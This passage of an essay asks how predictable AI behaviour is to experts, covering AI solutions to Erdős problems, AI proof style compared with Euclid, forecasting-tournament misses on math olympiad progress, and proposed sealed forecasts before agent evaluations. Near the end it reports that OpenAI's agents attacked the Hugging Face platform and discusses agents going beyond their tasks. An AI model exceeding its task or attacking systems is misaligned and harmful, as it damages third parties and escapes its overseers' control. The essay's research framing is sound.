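An earlier case from 2026 has better evidence about method. An amateur, Liam Price, gave a 60-year-old Erdős problem to GPT-5.4 Pro and received a solution from a single prompt. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in heise online's *Creative solution*, earlier papers had begun by moving the problem to a continuous setting, while the AI runs "consistently stayed in the discrete world". Those papers predate the AI's answer, so they record human choices made without hindsight. If there had been ten, all with the same opening, adding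 one to both the count for that opening and the count for any other would give a different opening a probability of 1/12, or 3.6 bits of surprise. Tao's word "consistently" suggests that the AI's choice was not due to chance.

But published papers leave out failed attempts, so several people may have tried the discrete route and given up. The papers also don't show what mathematicians would have predicted an AI system would do. Physics World reports that language models had previously solved Erdős problems with standard techniques. A forecaster who relied on that record would have given an unusual route a low probability.

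Both cases, like AlphaGo's move 37, are famous because they were surprising. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts entries in a public register of AI work on Erdős problems, with data to the end of June 2026. By one of its two counts, AI worked with little human help in 57 cases where nobody identified comparable literature, and in another 24 where people found comparable literature only afterwards. So about 30% of the 81 results that had no known precedent at first turned out to have one. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* also warns that many AI solutions have proved less original than they appeared. A fair estimate of how surprising AI proofs are would use a random sample from such a register, along with mathematicians' forecasts for problems still unsolved.

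*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI proofs with those in Euclid's *Elements*, which avoids picking famous results. It measures how similar two proofs are by the earlier results each one cites. Proofs from separate AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as to the human proofs, and AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge on more complex propositions. The measure resembles a plan distance, and the divergence on complex propositions fits the idea that AI differs most from people where there is more room to differ. But Euclid gives only one human proof of most propositions. Two modern mathematicians who proved them independently might also differ from Euclid and from each other, and more so on the complex ones. Without that comparison, the results show that AI proofs have a consistent style but don't show that experts would fail to predict them.

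### Forecasts of AI progress and of agents' behaviour

Recorded probabilities are easier to find for outcomes than for methods. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 that included questions about AI. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which gives a surprisal of 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results still suggested that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

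These errors count against the view that outcomes are the easy part to predict, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's claim. He is predicting what happens when a player known to be stronger meets a weaker one, whereas the forecasters in 2022 had to predict when a strong enough player would exist. Several underestimates in a row also aren't independent evidence, since a single unexpected acceleration in AI research would raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

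A researcher could separate the two kinds of error by giving forecasters a new model's scores on ten benchmarks and asking them to predict its score on an eleventh. This is like using a chess rating to predict results against new opponents. If those forecasts were accurate but forecasts of next year's scores were not, the forecasters' difficulty would be in predicting how fast AI improves rather than what a system of known ability can achieve.

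Most evidence about how agents behave is published afterwards. In August 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR described how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face the month before, but such accounts can't show how likely experts would have considered that behaviour beforehand. To measure this, developers could ask outside experts for sealed forecasts before each evaluation of a new agent. The experts would give probabilities for whether the agent will go beyond its task and, if so, which broad approach it will take.

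Rare behaviour would take many runs to study. If an agent went beyond its task in 1% of runs, 500 runs would produce about five cases, too few to check experts' probabilities for several approaches. Researchers could test much sooner whether experts can predict an agent's ordinary choices, such as how it repairs a faulty program, because these occur in every run. The results would not show whether the same experts can predict what the agent does when it breaks the rules.
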